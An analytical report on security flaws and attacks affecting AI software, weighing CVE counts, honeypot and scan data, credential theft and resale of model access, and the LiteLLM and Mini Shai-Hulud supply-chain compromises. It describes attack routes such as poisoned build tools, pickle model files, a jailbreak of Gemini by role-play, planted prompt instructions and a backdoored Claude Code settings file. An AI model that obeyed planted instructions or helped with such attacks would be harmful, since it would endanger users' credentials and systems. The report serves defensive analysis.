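TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, has produced a very broad count. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, searched 330,239 CVE entries and classified 6,086 from the years 2018 to 2025 as AI-related. They filtered the entries by keyword, and a language model then checked the results and sorted them into eight categories:

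| Category | Examples of what it covers | Flaws | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | Nvidia drivers and libraries | 3,127 | 18% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | TensorFlow, PyTorch | 1,624 | 32.9% |
| LLM tools and applications | Langflow, Dify | 1,243 | 45.1% |
| AI model security | Software that serves models | 876 | 40.3% |
| AI data pipelines | Programs that collect and prepare data | 755 | 27% |
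| Agentic AI | Agents and the limits on their actions | 363 | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | Package managers, model registries | 114 | 46.5% |
| MCP servers | Tool connections for agents | 102 | 38.2% |

The category counts add up to 8,204, which is 2,118 more than the total number of flaws, because one flaw can belong to several categories. For example, a flaw in an MCP server that lets an agent run forbidden commands could count under both MCP servers and agentic AI. At most 2,118 flaws appear in more than one category. The last three categories, which get much of the attention in discussions of AI security, together contain at most 579 different flaws, less than 10 percent of the total.

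None of the categories corresponds to frontier systems. Despite its name, "AI model security" consists of flaws in serving infrastructure, inference engines and validation systems, which many companies run for themselves. The largest category is ambiguous because each flaw in an Nvidia driver gets one vulnerability number, though the same driver may be installed on a student's gaming computer and a frontier developer's training cluster.

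Only 3,257 of the 6,086 flaws have a severity score. Of these, 1,593 are high or critical, which is 48.9 percent of the scored flaws but 26.2 percent of all flaws. The table's percentages appear to be based on all flaws in a category, including unscored ones, so the low figure for hardware may partly reflect missing scores. Severity scores rate how much damage a flaw could do, not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

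TrendAI's classification seems loose. It found 95 MCP flaws in 2025 and none in 2024, yet its MCP total is 102. The other seven would have to date from 2023 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. Seven entries hardly affect the overall total, but TrendAI's account of its method gives no error rate for judging the other 6,079.

TrendAI counted 2,130 AI flaws in 2025, up 34.6 percent from 2024, while all CVE entries rose 17.9 percent. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in a large and growing count. Girnus and colleagues infer from the growth in LLM tools that attackers are following AI into production. But a CVE entry shows only that somebody, often a researcher, found and published a flaw. TrendAI's AI count jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, for example, because Google systematically audited TensorFlow.

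Girnus and colleagues also write that LLM tools now dominate the flaws, with 756 in 2025. But they forecast 1,000 to 1,300 hardware flaws in 2026, which they describe as an increase of 10 to 43 percent. That implies hardware had about 909 flaws in 2025, more than LLM tools, although the number in LLM tools was growing much faster.

### What a narrower definition does

Excluding the hardware category reduces the total from 6,086 flaws to 2,959. There is a good case for excluding it, since graphics drivers were in use long before chatbots, but flaws in them could still affect a bank that runs its own models on Nvidia chips.

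The differences between companies are even larger. For 2024, TrendAI counts 1,583 AI flaws, Wallarm, which sells protection for APIs, counted more than 400, and Fluency Security counts four. Fluency criticises Wallarm for including almost anything connected to an API. It restricts its own count to AI frameworks and their implementations, but its 13 entries for 2025 include a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for tuning computer motherboards.

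The definition also affects where the flaws appear to be. All four of Fluency Security's entries for 2024 involve prompt injection, so on that count every AI flaw that year involved the way a model reads text. In TrendAI's data, the most common type of flaw is cross-site scripting, an old web weakness that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser. It accounts for 62 of the 664 AI entries with a recorded type, followed by code injection with 45. Anyone who quotes a share of "AI vulnerabilities" therefore has to say which definition produced it. The catalogue offers limited help, as participants at a July 2026 meeting identified gaps in how entries map to products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

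### What developers report to each other

Many security problems never reach the catalogue. Developers discuss them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million discussions from projects on the two sites to find those about security. Only about 1 percent contained explicit security keywords, so the researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to recognise the rest.

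This produced 312,868 security discussions, of which only 320, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE number. Little of what worries developers therefore appears in the CVE catalogue. The ratio doesn't measure the share of flaws the catalogue misses, since many discussions may concern the same flaw or something too minor for an entry.

Nguyen and colleagues then read a sample of 753 posts and gave each one or more labels for the problems it described. They had discarded another 116 posts, or 13.3 percent of those they examined, because the classifier had wrongly picked them out. The labels fall into four themes:

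| Theme | Labels | Share | Share without compatibility problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | 52% |
| External tools and services | 339 | 22% | 28% |
| Model | 164 | 11% | 14% |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6% |

The last column is there because the study defines security broadly enough to include accidents that make a system unavailable. Its largest group of software problems, with 325 labels, is incompatibilities, such as a program that crashes on an unfamiliar file type. Most security staff would call that an ordinary bug. Excluding this group raises the combined share for models and data from 16 to 20 percent, which doesn't change the overall picture.

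The sampling probably overstates the share of model problems. The researchers drew 368 posts from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, although GitHub supplied about 97 percent of the security discussions in the full collection. Hugging Face is organised around models, so its users are likely to discuss model problems more often.

Another reason for caution is that developers may write mostly about problems they can solve. The study found 369 labels for solutions to software problems but only 33 for models and 6 for data. A programmer can replace a library that has a vulnerability, but may see little point in opening a discussion about a model that follows planted instructions. The study also covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out weaknesses that staff at frontier developers discuss on internal systems, such as those in a training cluster.

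### Packages and model files

The amount of surrounding software helps explain why it produces so many reports. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented use in production, covering data collection, model training and model use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other packages they need to work. Following those packages' own dependencies to the end of the chain gives 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

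Any of the 11,508 packages could be the starting point for a supply-chain attack like the one on the gateway library LiteLLM early in 2026, but the count doesn't show how many contain a serious flaw. There may also be no single company that runs all 48 projects. Because the stack includes training software, frontier developers could be running some of the same packages, and a compromised one would give an attacker a way into a frontier system.

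In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, the same team that studied developers' discussions traced unsafe models from Hugging Face into other people's code (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). They started with 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged. A common danger is the file format rather than what the model has learned. Some model files use Python's "pickle" format, which can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. Those commands can install malware even if the model answers every question correctly.

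The researchers searched GitHub for the names of the flagged models and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 percent, in 5,040 repositories (a repository is the folder that holds a project's code). One sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories, and users had adapted it into 24 other models. In the recurring code patterns around the flagged models, the researchers found no step that checked where a model came from or made it safe to load. Some programmers had turned on a setting that allows a downloaded model to run its own code.

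These figures measure adoption, and the number of dangerous installations is probably much smaller than 5,040. The most frequently mentioned model, found in 350 repositories, is a Hugging Face test file used mainly for automatic checks. When the researchers excluded test files and kept only Python code they could analyse, 817 repositories remained. The study doesn't record whether anyone's computer ran a malicious command.

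### The flaws that attackers have used

A known exploited vulnerability is a catalogued flaw with evidence of real attacks. VulnCheck, which sells information about exploits, added 495 to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 163 of them, about a third, were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites. Another 68 were in network edge devices such as firewalls, and 28, or 5.7 percent, were in AI products.

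VulnCheck names 18 products or makers for those 28 flaws: Langflow, Majordomo, LiteLLM, LoLLMs, PraisonAI, Ollama, InternLM, Comfy, Gradio, Budibase, OpenClaw, n8n, MLflow, MCPJam Inspector, Mintplex Labs, Dify, FlowiseAI and Anyscale Ray. Most are tools for building agents and workflows or for running models locally, and none is a hosted frontier model. The definition is broad here too, since Majordomo appears to be a home-automation program. InternLM is the closest to a model developer, because a Chinese laboratory uses the name for its open-weight models and the tools that run them.

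*Pwning the AI Stack*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes Langflow as an open-source platform for building agents and workflows. VulnCheck watched attackers break into Langflow through two separate flaws, collect credentials that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, install cryptocurrency miners, and try to reach other machines. The attackers got in through the software around frontier models, but one of their aims was probably paid access to the models themselves.

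AI products may be somewhat more attractive to attackers than their number of flaws would suggest. In TrendAI's data, they account for 4.4 percent of all CVE entries in 2025. Excluding roughly 909 hardware flaws lowers that to 2.5 percent, which is a fairer comparison with VulnCheck's list because that list contains no graphics drivers. By the lower figure, AI products are about twice as common among exploited flaws as among catalogued ones. This is weak evidence, because the comparison combines two companies' definitions and two different periods, and 28 flaws is a small sample.

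Lists of exploited flaws also depend on who compiles them. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws in its own catalogue and 82 in CISA's, while VulnCheck lists 495. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in the website software WordPress, were the first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to the growing number of CVE entries for WordPress plug-ins. The AI figures also depend on how the data are collected. VulnCheck's own decoy machines recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws and 51 of the other 467. Attackers may be searching widely for AI tools, or VulnCheck may have set up many decoys that run them.

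Most catalogued flaws never appear on any list of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026 there were 1.4 newly listed exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE entries. New entries had grown by 45 percent over the previous six months and exploited flaws by 10 percent, so a rapid rise in catalogued AI vulnerabilities would be a poor measure of how fast attacks are rising. Even VulnCheck's list counts each exploited flaw only once, however often attackers use it, so it can't show how attacks divide between AI products.

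The absence of frontier models from the 28 is weak evidence that attackers leave them alone. An intruder with an employee's stolen password doesn't need a software flaw, and neither does a distillation attack. If someone broke into a frontier developer's training cluster through an unpatched firewall, VulnCheck would list the flaw under network edge devices, because it categorizes flaws by vulnerable product, not by victim.

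## What monitoring of live attacks and internet scans show

Security companies also investigate break-ins for clients, look for abuse of their own services, scan the internet for unprotected machines and set up decoys for attackers to find. Unlike a catalogue of flaws, these methods can show what attackers do, but each gives only a partial picture.

### Google's assessment of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", while the software that connects them to tools and data can be vulnerable. It had seen no attacker break through the core security of a frontier model. Attackers instead used familiar supply-chain methods, such as hiding malicious code in popular libraries, and the group said the AI software ecosystem had become "a primary target for exploitation".

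The group drew on break-ins investigated by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, on abuse of Google's model Gemini, and on its own research into attackers. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025, roughly a year's work for 250 people. Some of Mandiant's clients presumably never announced their break-ins, so Google probably knows of cases that no public collection contains.

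However, the group doesn't say how many times attackers tried to compromise frontier models, so readers can't judge how resilient the models are. If 10 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If 10,000 had all failed, it could be no higher than about 0.03 percent. Only the second result would make "highly resilient" a fair description. The group also doesn't count attacks on the surrounding software, so its assessment can't be used to calculate what share of attacks target frontier models.

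It is also unclear what "direct compromise" means. The same edition describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor so that it would help them find flaws in devices such as routers. Google classes this as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, so the claim can't mean that frontier models always resist manipulation. It more plausibly means that Google saw nobody take over a model or the machines it runs on. On that reading, a frontier model inside an insurer's assistant could still obey an instruction planted in an email.

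Google develops frontier models, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as resilient. It also makes a lot of the surrounding software, so its interests are mixed. It can observe attacks on Gemini closely but probably sees much less of what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic. In the February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group had also reported frequent attempts to extract its models' abilities, although it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups. The two editions agree, but both come from Google, so the second adds little independent support.

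### Theft of AI assets from other companies

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the next edition of its report on 8 September 2026. According to SecurityBrief Asia, it relied on the same kinds of evidence but described a wider range of targets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AI coding tools had become "a primary target". Google had used the same phrase in May about AI software in general, so the phrase doesn't mean that coding tools are the top target.

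Coding assistants attract attackers partly because of what they store. Infostealers, programs that collect passwords from infected computers, have traditionally targeted browser data. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some now also look for the assistants' configuration files, which may contain access keys in plain text. The criminal group UNC6780, known for poisoning software packages, has hidden malware in the assistants' project folders.

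An attack can also start through an assistant. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a case from Google's November edition in which a North Korean group attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group changed a settings file for Claude Code so that the program downloaded a backdoor whenever a user started it. The attackers presumably wanted cryptocurrency, and the frontier model behind the assistant was neither their entry point nor their objective.

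In other cases, the attackers did want AI models, but not frontier ones. In one theft that Mandiant investigated, the attackers took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish both unless the victim paid. Mitchell also describes an attack on a company that generates media with AI, in which the thieves took source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets and used them for extortion. According to Infosecurity Magazine, such thefts affected technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe.

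An extortionist only needs to steal material valuable or embarrassing enough that its owner will pay to keep it private. A modest model trained on confidential drug research may suit this purpose better than a more capable model whose developer already publishes its weights. Extortion therefore makes any company that has built something of its own with AI a worthwhile target, in addition to the few frontier developers.

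Google attributes an espionage campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions in North America to UNC6508, a group that it links to China. The group specifically sought proprietary AI research, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A university laboratory with a new training method may be a target even if it could never afford to train a frontier model.

These thefts don't divide cleanly between frontier systems and the software around them, because some targets, such as a drug company's own model, are neither. Suppose that, of 20 thefts in which the attackers wanted an AI asset, two were aimed at frontier developers, eight at other organisations' models or research, and ten at access keys. AI models or research would be the objective in up to half of the cases, but frontier developers would be the target in only a tenth. Someone who read "half of attackers want AI models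 or research" as a statement about OpenAI and its competitors would overstate their share fivefold.

### How internet scans find open AI servers

A scan measures exposure by sending a short connection request to an internet address and a port, a numbered channel on the machine. If the machine responds, the scanning program requests harmless information, such as a version number, and compares the reply with those of known products. The model-running program Ollama is easy to find because it listens on port 11434 unless its owner changes the setting. Search engines such as Shodan store scan results, so researchers can often look up exposed servers without contacting them.

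The same approach works for the servers that connect agents to tools. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that these servers are generally meant to run on the user's machine or inside a trusted network, and the MCP specification doesn't require them to check who is calling. If an owner puts one on the public internet without protection, any outsider can request a list of its tools, which may read files, query a database or run commands.

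*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports one of the larger counts. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2 percent had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the web server require credentials before it returns anything. Some of the others may still have required a login, because many web applications load a page before asking the user to log in, and a test for the gate alone would miss that protection.

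Mysterium VPN sells virtual private networks, so it benefits when people worry about what strangers can reach. This may affect which figure the company puts in the headline, though it is no reason to think the count is wrong. "Only 2 percent had a gate" is more alarming than the number of endpoints where a stranger could do damage, which would be harder to measure.

Internet scans can find many more reachable AI servers than usable ones. *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025), from the private networking vendor Tailscale, describes a scan by the security team Cisco Talos. The scan found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, most of them within ten minutes. Only about 20 percent, or some 220, were hosting models that an outsider could use, though an intruder might still have been able to use the rest in other ways.

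*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, combined a Shodan search for Ollama in April 2026 with direct requests to 254 addresses in nine EU countries. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate, for instance, the share of servers with a usable model to within about six percentage points. It is less useful for judging how valuable the servers are, because a few of them might hold nearly all the sensitive data.

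Many exposed servers may not belong to companies. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reports that 56 percent of exposed AI systems are on home internet connections. MEXC is not a strong source for a technical measurement, but if the figure is roughly right, many of the exposed systems are hobbyists' computers. A break-in there might use some of the owner's electricity and compromise their privacy, but it wouldn't harm thousands of customers.

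Internet scans can't show how exposure divides between frontier systems and everything else. OpenAI's interface answers requests from anywhere on the internet, but a scan for unprotected servers doesn't list it, because OpenAI means it to be public and requires a key. Scans would also miss a badly configured training cluster on a developer's internal network or an employee's stolen password. Frontier systems would therefore be almost absent from the results even if their internal security were poor. The results can also include decoys that other researchers have set up to look like unprotected servers.

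### What decoy servers record

A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks like a real service but has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects is there by mistake, out of curiosity or with hostile intent. The operator records what each visitor requests, so a honeypot gives better evidence of attackers' behaviour than a scan does. For example, a visitor that only requests a list of models may be checking what is available, while one that sends a long programming task probably wants free computing power.

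VulnCheck's decoys show that attackers were trying to exploit flaws in AI products on machines they found on the internet, not only on those of carefully chosen victims. But how often decoys record attacks on AI products depends on what they imitate.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A company runs 40 decoys that look like Ollama servers and 10 that look like firewalls, and each decoy receives 30 visits a day. After 90 days, the Ollama decoys have recorded 108,000 visits and the firewall decoys 27,000. A press release could accurately report that 80 percent of the attacks hit AI servers, even though every decoy received the same number of visits. Comparing visits per decoy would remove this error.

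That correction still wouldn't help measure attacks on frontier systems. An outsider can easily imitate an Ollama server because anyone can download the real program. To imitate a frontier developer's training cluster convincingly, an outsider would have to copy its addresses, staff accounts and internal traffic, which only the developer could do well. Published figures from ordinary AI decoys therefore provide almost no information about how often attackers try to get into OpenAI or Anthropic.

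Some attackers seek out open AI servers for profit. MEXC reports that the security company Pillar Security identified a criminal network it calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which looks for servers on port 11434 that require no password. The criminals take over the servers' computing power and sell it to people who want to run AI tasks cheaply. These servers usually run open-weight models, so customers who want a frontier model need access to somebody's paid account.

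### Theft and resale of access to paid models

Stolen access to a frontier model can be very expensive for the account holder. Google and Mandiant described several such thefts from 2026 in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

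Stealing AI access starts with obtaining a credential. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected keys for AI services from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' security alerts. Programs also keep keys in .env configuration files. Mysterium VPN's *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026) explains that a single forgotten setting on a web server can make such a file public.

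Most often, however, the attackers used a stolen credential for the victim's cloud account, such as a service account key or a GitHub access token. They then looked for more credentials and created their own accounts. One attacker exploited a flaw in the gateway LiteLLM to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Another created and deleted short-lived accounts to get around usage limits, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

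In several incidents, the AI services in the victim's cloud account were switched off, and the attackers turned them on. A company can therefore lose money to this crime without using AI. In such a case, the entry point is better described as an ordinary cloud account with the option to buy model access than as surrounding AI software. Counting every theft of model access under "AI software" would overstate the role of gateways and agent tools.

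The intruders often leave it to others to sell the stolen access. Resale services, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool stolen credentials from many victims and send their subscribers' requests through them. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to the most advanced models. Google estimates that a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250 and believes Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys.

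In one case, an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The average of just under $2 per call suggests long tasks or expensive models. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn $1 million, so thieves can cause losses far larger than their own income. They also have little reason to limit their use of somebody else's account.

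The model works as intended. It receives a valid key and answers the request, so the developer may notice only a sudden rise in a customer's usage. Classified by entry point, these thefts are attacks on the surrounding software or the ordinary cloud account, but many of them target the frontier system, because the subscribers are paying for its answers. The customer whose account was used must pay the bill unless the provider agrees to cancel it.

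Other attackers get access at the developers' expense. The May edition describes scripts that automatically register premium accounts and immediately cancel them, and tools that pool many accounts for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. The developer gives free trials to people who never intend to pay, and pooling makes it harder to see who is sending which request. Neither method involves breaking into a customer's systems.

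There are signs that the trade is growing, but no good measure of its size. Mitchell reports that average underground prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and some coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Google attributes this to rising demand. Prices could also have risen because providers cancelled stolen accounts faster, reducing the supply. The typical theft may cost much less than the $1 million bills, which are among the worst cases Mandiant saw. Clients are also more likely to call in an expensive investigator after a large loss than a small one.

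### Why patient attackers are hard to count

Traffic volume is a poor measure of an attack's importance, because automated attacks generate a lot of traffic with little effort. Suppose one criminal runs a program that checks each of 50 decoys once an hour. The decoys would record 36,000 visits in 30 days. If a spy spent the same month studying an engineer at a frontier developer, stole her password and logged in once, the decoys would record nothing, and the developer's own logs would show a login by a valid user.

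The methods differ in what they could record of an attack:

| Attack | Internet scan | Decoy server | Incident investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for open model servers | Shows the open servers, not the search | Records it well | Rarely hear of it |
| Theft of a key from public code | Shows nothing | Records it only if the key is bait | Hear of it if the bill is large |
| Espionage with a stolen staff password | Shows nothing | Records nothing | Hear of it if the victim notices and calls them |
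| Distillation through paid accounts | Shows nothing | Records nothing | Rarely hear of it, since the evidence is in the developer's logs |

Google's own findings illustrate the problem. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker focused on attackers who let AI agents carry out whole stages of a break-in. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agents' software currently "trade[s] stealth for velocity" and leaves traces that make the attacks easier to catch. Some of the evidence came from a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google had also found a criminal's collection of more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys in an exposed directory. Attackers who secure their servers are less likely to end up in such a report.

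More careful groups avoid systems that defenders monitor. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by UNC6508, the group that sought AI research. The group installed open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, so its prompts never passed through a commercial provider that might have monitored them. Its campaign had been running for several years.

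Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects noisy agent-driven attacks to become stealthier as the tools improve. Google has an interest in this forecast, since Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings together with a defence product built on Gemini. But if the forecast is right, a fall in recorded attack traffic would not by itself show that AI systems were safer, because attackers could have become better at hiding.

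## Case reports: attacks through the software around AI models

Detailed accounts of single attacks can show how an attacker got from the entry point to the objective, and how much the AI component mattered. If the attack would have worked just as well with ordinary software in its place, the AI was incidental. These accounts can't show how common such attacks are, because investigators mostly write up the large or unusual ones.

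### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Most software companies use an automated build system, often called a CI/CD pipeline. It downloads the packages a program needs, runs tests and, if other people use the program, uploads the finished version to a public registry. Other companies' build systems then download it. A build system needs passwords and keys for this work, so malicious code running inside it can steal them and use them to tamper with the next project.

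The criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, did this several times in March 2026. It first compromised Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, the Trivy team contained the initial attack within about three hours, but Aqua disclosed on 22 March that the attackers had got back in. The next day, the group took over a scanning tool from another security company, Checkmarx. It redirected all 35 of the tool's version labels to malicious code, so customers who asked for an older version also received the malware.

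On 24 March the attack spread to LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway that is also available as a library. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to check its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses that let the attackers in. The build system wasn't set to use a particular version of Trivy, so it ran the poisoned one. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the keys, although scanning didn't require them.

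The attackers used the keys to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (March 2026), the malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. If the insurer's build system had rebuilt the claims assistant with the newest LiteLLM while a malicious version was available, the malware would have sent the attackers any keys on the machine.

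Some victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as a dependency. Companies that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP then made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP also sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals. The attackers got in through ordinary security software and were after any credentials they could sell.

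### Why a gateway is a rich target

LiteLLM is a gateway that can connect a program to more than 100 models, and it stores the access keys for every provider in use. If an insurer's programmers instead connected each application to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately, a thief might have to search several machines to find all the keys. The gateway also handles the text of every request, so an intruder who kept access to it could read customers' correspondence.

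The security company CloudSEK lists the keys for AI models and the gateway's settings among the material exposed in March, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes the broader claim that the attacker compromised one package and "got the keys to everything".

The attackers in March benefited mainly from the number of programmers who install LiteLLM as a library, rather than from its role as a gateway. The malware took secrets from any machine on which it ran, whether or not LiteLLM used them. Customers who ran the company's official gateway image, a package containing the gateway and everything it needs, were not affected, because that image specified exact versions of its components. A popular charting library could have served the attackers almost as well, though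 its users would have had fewer AI keys to steal.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company then signed its images and allowed only an account tied to one laptop in the office to publish releases. Despite these measures, an attacker published a malicious version on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that the company accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and put the key on a list for cancellation, but forgot to cancel it. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub account. The token gave the attacker control over all of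 LiteLLM's code. The attacker then searched the build systems and found the tokens of two more engineers.

The laptop rule might have slowed the attacker, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week to publish bug fixes faster. Any two engineers could release a version together, and the attacker had enough tokens to act as both. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway. The company's own system then built and signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

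The attacker focused more on AI than TeamPCP had in March. Wang writes that inside LiteLLM's systems, the attacker mainly sought tokens for paid access to models. The malware that customers received looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It also tried to read the keys stored in a gateway's database, though researchers don't know whether this worked anywhere. This time, the official gateway images were also malicious.

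About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The security company Wiz observed this and linked it to LLMjacking. The attacker got in through a key that had not been cancelled, but one of their aims was almost certainly to use frontier models at other people's expense.

Early reports gave a different cause. Help Net Security reported on 22 October that the attacker had probably taken the tokens from log files, where Claude Code sometimes wrote them. A researcher classifying the incident that day could reasonably have recorded an AI tool as part of the cause. LiteLLM withdrew its early assumptions a day later, when it traced the attack to the key. The company had kept the owner's token on an agent platform, but a forgotten key to any internal tool that held the token would have had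 the same effect.

### How many victims LiteLLM's users were

Estimates for March vary because they count different things. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK gives a figure of more than 2,500 organisations, including Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco, and says 434,000 build pipelines were exposed. It stresses that exposure doesn't prove a compromise and, in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, describes its figures as a reconstruction that needs independent verification.

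The figure of 434,000 looks too high to be the number of pipelines that ran the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or about 2,360 a minute. At that rate, there would have been roughly 94,000 downloads in the 40 or so minutes that LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available, or about 425,000 in the roughly three hours that Snyk reports. In either case, only some of those downloads would have been of the malicious versions.

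The October attack suggests roughly how many malicious downloads the March attack produced. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version in October. That version was on PyPI for 104 minutes, during which LiteLLM would normally have had about 237,000 downloads, so roughly one in five was malicious. At the same rate, the March attack would have produced about 20,000 malicious downloads in 40 minutes or 88,000 in three hours. These estimates don't refute CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines, because one download can supply several pipelines if a company keeps its own copy. They do suggest that the figure is better read as the number of pipelines the malware could have reached.

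Martin reports that by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release. Companies may still have been investigating, and many of the 49,000 downloads were probably repeated or automatic. Nobody has published a credible total for the losses.

The Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials across its whole campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). They put the cleanup cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If it were $300 million across 1,000 organisations, the average would be $300,000. But the campaign also hit many packages unrelated to AI, and the police don't say how much of the cost came from LiteLLM.

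The police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, in August. They allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido quoted by Help Net Security, wrote that TeamPCP was not especially sophisticated but was dangerous because it quickly used other people's published exploits and malware.

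### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

Eriksen says that TeamPCP also cloned Shai-Hulud, a worm whose author is unknown. A worm is a program that spreads without further help from its author. The original Shai-Hulud infected more than 180 JavaScript packages in September 2025 by stealing programmers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their other packages.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the copy, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, first appeared in April 2026 in packages related to the business software company SAP. The largest wave came on 11 May and, according to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026), compromised more than 170 packages, including some from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, and from the French model developer Mistral AI. The worm took over projects' automated release systems and obtained valid permission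 to publish, so the infected versions came through official channels. It then collected cloud keys and other credentials from the machines of people who installed them.

The poisoned Mistral package is a library that programs use to send requests to Mistral's models. It comes from a model developer but is part of the surrounding software, because a malicious copy endangers the credentials of the people who install it. The attackers must have obtained the right to publish it, but this is normally separate from access to a model's weights. LiteLLM also sends requests to Mistral's models but was not affected by this wave. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (May 2026) explains that its code calls Mistral's API directly and never installs the library.

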